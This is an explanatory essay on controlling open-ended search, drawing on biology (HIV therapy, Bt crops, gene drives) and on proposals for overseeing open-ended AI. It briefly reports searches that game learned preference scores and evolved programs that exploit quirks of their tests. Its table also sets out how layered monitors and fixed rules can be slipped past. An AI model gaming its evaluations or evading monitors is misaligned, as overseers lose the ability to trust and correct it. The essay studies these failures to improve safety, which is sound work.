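The most direct way to steer a search is to reject bad candidates. But the search usually has to run a candidate to find out whether it is bad, and by then the damage may already be done. A robot that tests a violent way of walking can break itself during the test. The alternative is to find good results without ever evaluating catastrophic ones, which Ecoffet and colleagues call "selective discovery".

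In a simple proposed benchmark, novelty search must find as many new behaviours as possible without testing one that crashes into a wall. A harder version gives the search one list of things to find and another of things to avoid. To do well, a search would have to predict a candidate's behaviour from its relatives. The model in *Predict Before You Modify* makes this kind of prediction one step ahead, but it predicts performance rather than harm.

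A long search also gives a filter many chances to fail. If a filter misses 1% of harmful candidates and the search produces 100 of them, at least one gets through with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the harmful candidates also score well, any that get through may leave many descendants.

People can replace the filter and choose the parents themselves. This works well for traits they can see, and Ecoffet and colleagues cite an experiment that bred tame foxes in only 30 generations. But judging candidates by eye takes a lot of time. Each of Woolley and Stanley's attempts to re-evolve Picbreeder images could produce up to 4.5 million candidates, and a person who looked at each one for a second would need 52 days without a break.

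One way to reduce the number of choices people have to make is to train a model on a sample of their choices and let it make the rest. Ecoffet and colleagues propose studying this, since it has worked in searches with a fixed objective. However, the model's prediction of what people like is then a score, and a search can find unintended ways to raise it, as it can with any score.

Experimenters can also limit what the search can affect by running it in a simulation or on an isolated computer. Ecoffet and colleagues expect many of the near-term risks of open-ended search to arise when the results are transferred to the real world, because it differs from the simulation. They suggest rehearsing the transfer with two simulations, a crude one for the search and a more detailed one that stands in for reality. For POET, the program that evolves obstacle courses, researchers could change some of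 the physical constants. This is easy to do, but it tests only the differences that someone thought to include.

Two biological cases show how badly a release can go. "Killer bees" came from an attempt to increase honey production. People brought cane toads to Australia to solve another problem, but the toads didn't solve it and caused great ecological harm. In both cases, people knew the organism before they moved it but did not foresee what it would do in its new surroundings.

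### Returning to a checkpoint

A computer search can also return to a saved state. The forking search, which takes the likelier of two branches with probability 0.9 at every step, shows how much this can help. A run takes the likelier branch at all 50 forks with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, so repeating whole runs until one does this takes about 194 runs on average, or 9,700 steps.

Suppose the experimenter saves the search every five steps and checks whether the last five forks went the right way. If they didn't, the experimenter goes back to the previous save and tries again. Each block of five succeeds with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so it takes 1.7 attempts on average. All ten blocks take about 85 steps.

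More generally, if p is the chance of taking the right branch and the experimenter checks every b steps, a path of n steps takes

n/pᵇ

steps on average. More frequent checks always reduce the number of steps, but checking also costs something. The last column of the table assumes that one check costs as much as 20 steps.

| Steps between checks | Average steps | Average checks | Total cost, in steps |
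|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 56 | 1,167 |
| 5 | 85 | 17 | 423 |
| 10 | 143 | 14 | 430 |
| 25 | 696 | 28 | 1,254 |
| 50 | 9,702 | 194 | 13,582 |

With these costs, checking after every step is nearly three times as expensive as checking after every five, but waiting until the end is far worse than either.

The saving depends on recognising wrong blocks at the checkpoints. Suppose the check never rejects a correct block but accepts a wrong one 10% of the time. With checks every five steps, the chance that all ten accepted blocks are correct drops to about 51%. If the check accepts half of the wrong blocks, the chance is 5%. If it accepts every block, the chance is 0.5%, the same as with no checkpoints.

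Stanley would say that nobody can make such a check for an ambitious goal, because early stepping stones rarely resemble the result. This argument is much weaker against checks for known harms. An experimenter can test whether a program deletes files outside its own folder without knowing what its descendants will be able to do.

Even for a known harm, returning to the last checkpoint that tested clean may not be enough. If growth on citrate were a harm, Lenski's group might try to undo it by restarting from a frozen sample after finding citrate users at generation 31,500. The sample from generation 31,000 might pass a test for citrate use, but its population would already have the mutations that made citrate use more likely to evolve. To restore the original odds, the group would have to go back more than 11,000 generations, to a time when a test for citrate use would have shown nothing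 unusual.

Ecoffet and colleagues propose a similar experiment for open-ended programs. Researchers would run a search for a fixed time, copy it, continue each copy with different random numbers, and measure how far the copies diverge. If nearly all the copies later developed the same fault, its cause would probably lie before the split, and the researchers should return to an earlier save. If only a few did, trying again from the split might avoid the fault.

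Restoring a saved state resets the search but doesn't undo its effects elsewhere, such as a message that a program has sent or an animal that someone has released.

### How people steer evolution in nature

Medicine and farming provide evidence about controlling evolution outside a computer. *Steering and controlling evolution* (Lässig, Mustonen and Nourmohammad, 2023) describes interventions that either lead a population to a new function or stop it from escaping a treatment. Preventing escape can succeed even when forecasts are rough.

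In the 1990s, for example, doctors began giving HIV patients three drugs at once, after a mathematical model predicted that this would prevent or slow the evolution of drug resistance. *Towards evolutionary predictions* explains that the model was partly wrong but its broad prediction held, and the treatment saved many lives. The reasoning doesn't require knowing which mutation will come next. If, for instance, one virus in 100,000 could resist each drug, and resistance to each were independent, only one in 10¹⁵ could resist all three.

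Farmers use a different method to slow resistance in insects. Some cotton and maize plants carry bacterial genes for Bt toxins, which kill insects that eat the crop. The designers chose toxins for which resistance was rare and recessive, meaning an insect normally needs a resistance gene from both parents to survive. Farmers also plant a refuge of ordinary crops, where insects without the resistance gene can live and breed.

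Suppose 1 in 1,000 copies of the gene is the resistant version and the insects mate at random. About 1 insect in 500 then carries a single resistant copy, but only 1 in a million carries two. A high dose of toxin kills the insects with one copy. The few survivors with two copies mostly mate with insects from the refuge, so their offspring have one copy and die on the toxic crop. Later studies found that the strategy worked better where its assumptions were true and where growers followed it. According to the review, this is probably the most successful test of evolutionary predictions in modern agriculture.

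Gene drives are a form of control that populations can evolve to resist. A gene drive is a piece of DNA that cuts the matching chromosome and makes the cell copy the drive into the gap, so far more than half of the offspring inherit it. Researchers hope to use drives to change or eliminate mosquitoes that carry malaria. In early experiments, populations nearly always became resistant, because cells sometimes repaired the cut in a way that changed the target, and the drive could no longer cut it.

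Researchers then made drives that cut several sites at once, or that cut a gene the insect needs, so that many of the changes that would block the drive also harm the insect. In 2018 a group at Imperial College London aimed a drive at *doublesex*, a gene important for fertility. No resistance evolved, and all the laboratory mosquito populations died out, as the group had predicted. Laboratory populations are much smaller and less varied than wild ones.

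An intervention that ignores evolution can also make matters worse. *Interplay between evolutionary and epidemic time scales challenges the outcome of control* (2026) models an epidemic in which the pathogen's infectivity can evolve. Some policies that look best when the pathogen stays the same become counterproductive when it evolves, particularly if authorities lift them after the first peak. With evolution, reducing transmission and shortening the infectious period are also no longer equivalent. The model is deliberately simple, so it is stronger evidence that policies can backfire in this way than it is about which real policies would.

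### How often to intervene

Nourmohammad and Eksin (2019), in *Optimal evolutionary control for artificial selection on molecular phenotypes*, worked out how closely someone must watch an evolving population to control it. In the simplest version of their model, x is the average value of a trait, and natural selection favours x = 0. A breeder wants to keep x near a target T instead. Over a short time dt, the trait changes by

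dx = (−2kcx + u) dt + chance

where k is the variation within the population, c is the strength of natural selection and u is the breeder's push. Without a push, the average distance from zero shrinks to 37% of its starting value in a time of 1/(2kc), which Nourmohammad and Eksin call the characteristic time of natural evolution. After five such times, less than 1% remains.

The breeder pays a cost for being away from the target and another for pushing. Both grow with the square of their size, so a push twice as strong costs four times as much. For small pushes, the best policy is to push towards the target in proportion to the distance from it:

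u = −ka(x − T)

The strength a depends on how often the breeder can measure the population and act. If τ is the time between interventions, in units of the characteristic time, then the best strength compared with its value under continuous control is

a(τ)/a(0) = [1 − e^(−2τ) + 8cT²(1 − e^(−τ))] / [2τ(1 + 4cT²)]

With c = T = 1, this ratio is 94% for interventions 0.1 apart, 59% at 1, 18% at 5 and 9% at 10. When interventions are far apart, the population returns most of the way to its natural state before the breeder acts again, so the extra effort of a strong push brings little lasting benefit.

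Intervening much more often than once per characteristic time has diminishing returns. The breeder then learns more from each push about the population's later state, but the effort grows faster than the information. Nourmohammad and Eksin suggest intervening about once per characteristic time, or more often if the breeder's forecasts or rules are poor.

In Nourmohammad and Eksin's model, the best step can also look like a mistake. If two traits are linked so that pushing one towards its target pulls the other away, the best policy starts by pushing the second trait in the opposite direction to compensate. A breeder who judged each push by its immediate effect on that trait would reject this one. The policy can be calculated because the model accurately describes how the traits affect each other. When Nourmohammad and Eksin left the link out of the breeder's calculations, control took more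 effort and the traits missed their targets.

This result is theoretical and concerns a known target in a landscape with a single smooth peak, so it doesn't show how to reach an invention that nobody has thought of. It is more relevant to keeping a search away from a known harm, where it suggests that people should check faster-changing systems more often. A program that rewrites large parts of itself in an hour would need far more frequent checks than one that changes a few numbers a day.

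Control can also fail abruptly. In *Eco-evolutionary control of pathogens*, Lässig and Mustonen (2020) modelled a host whose antibodies bind to a pathogen that can evolve to escape them. They found a threshold between conditions where control succeeds and conditions where the pathogen's evolution compromises it. A few fitness measurements predict the outcome. If software searches have similar thresholds, a control method that worked well on a slow search could fail on a faster one with little warning.

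### Proposals for open-ended AI

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* that AI systems that keep producing new things need safety methods that change as they do. A test that a system passes today may be out of date once the system has evolved. They also think these systems face a trade-off among safety, novelty and speed, where improving any two tends to compromise the third. In drug discovery, they would accept slower and less novel results for safety, while in games or art they would allow more freedom.

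The table gives their main technical proposals, with a difficulty that each one faces.

| Proposal | How it would work | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Layered oversight | A cheap monitor looks at every product and passes doubtful ones to a stronger model or a person | A harmful product that looks normal to the cheap monitor goes no further |
| Limited exploration | The search may try only candidates within a set distance of familiar, safe ones | If the familiar set grows, many small steps can add up to a large change |
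| Complexity budget | A limit on complexity keeps products simple enough for people to understand | A simple product can still be harmful |
| Fixed rules | The search rejects anything that breaks a written list of rules | No list covers every kind of unsafe behaviour |
| Forecasting harm | A second open-ended system looks for harmful products that the first might reach | The second system may have to create the harmful products it is looking for |
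| Adaptive tests | Safety tests become harder as the system's abilities grow | Someone has to notice new abilities in order to test them |

Sheth and colleagues support their case with Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness, inferring from its novelty condition that it will be hard to foresee whether later products are safe.

That inference doesn't always hold, because predicting whether a product is safe takes much less detail than predicting the product itself. A program on a computer with no network connection might write text that nobody could predict, but an observer can still be sure that the program won't send it to anyone. The inference is stronger when safety depends on a rare event that could change everything after it, as the evolution of citrate use changed one of Lenski's populations. Learnability, the definition's other condition, supports their call for continuous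 oversight because it makes continued watching worthwhile.

In 2026 the same five researchers published *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, which argues that people should deal with these risks before using such systems on a large scale. It claims that the problems differ in kind from those of AI systems with a fixed task, and that existing safety frameworks are unlikely to solve them on their own. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *What If AI Never Stops Learning?* lists the research that the paper calls for, including oversight that adapts, constraints that still work in unfamiliar situations, tests for risks that build up over long runs, and ways to monitor whether a changing system still respects human values.

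Both papers argue for a position, and the 2025 paper reports no experiments of its own. Some of the methods it recommends have been used in other settings. Researchers have used safe exploration in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, and have evolved varied hostile prompts to find and repair weaknesses in ordinary language models. Ecoffet and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment in which human choices made novelty search more efficient, but the experiment didn't measure safety. Success in these settings doesn't show that a method will keep working on a search that changes for months. The HIV and Bt programmes are better evidence about long-term control, but they dealt with threats that people had already identified.

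### The case for leaving narrow searches alone

Sheth and colleagues acknowledge three objections to their proposals. Too much caution could hold the field back. Present open-ended systems may be too weak to do much harm, in which case safety work could wait. Safety work would also be pointless if these systems are impossible to control, but that objection is hard to reconcile with the biological cases, in which partial control was very valuable.

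The first two objections are most convincing for narrow searches, which pursue one well-defined result and then stop. When AlphaEvolve looks for a way to multiply matrices with fewer steps, anyone can check the answer with algebra, however strange the search's route was, so there is little reason to pay people to inspect every ancestor. Stanley accepts that objectives suit modest goals like this. Many such searches also stop improving early, as the runs Pelleriti and colleagues studied did, which leaves less time for small changes to add up.

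The products of these searches were never able to do harm, so a safety rule that wrongly rejects a few per cent of candidates can remove useful stepping stones without making anything safer. By Hughes's definition, a search that stops producing novelties is not open-ended either, so most of the proposals above are not meant for it.

However, a narrow objective doesn't limit what a search does in pursuit of it. Pelleriti's group found programs that exploited quirks of their tests, which matters if someone uses such a program. The search also has to run unfamiliar code to score it, so even a search with a harmless mathematical goal needs an isolated computer. These are ordinary precautions and don't require a theory of open-endedness.

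The Darwin Gödel Machine is harder to classify. It works towards a fixed benchmark score, but its products are agents that write and run code, including their own. An exact check of one answer is weak evidence of what such an agent will do on a different task. The amount of oversight a search needs therefore depends less on whether its goal is narrow than on whether people can fully check its products and limit what those products affect.

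Stanley's view of the future also complicates the exemption. He told SuperDataScience that people and intelligent machines will build on one another's ideas in an open-ended process, even if nobody runs an open-ended algorithm. If he is right, the results of a narrow search that is safe on its own can still become stepping stones in a larger search that no single experimenter controls.
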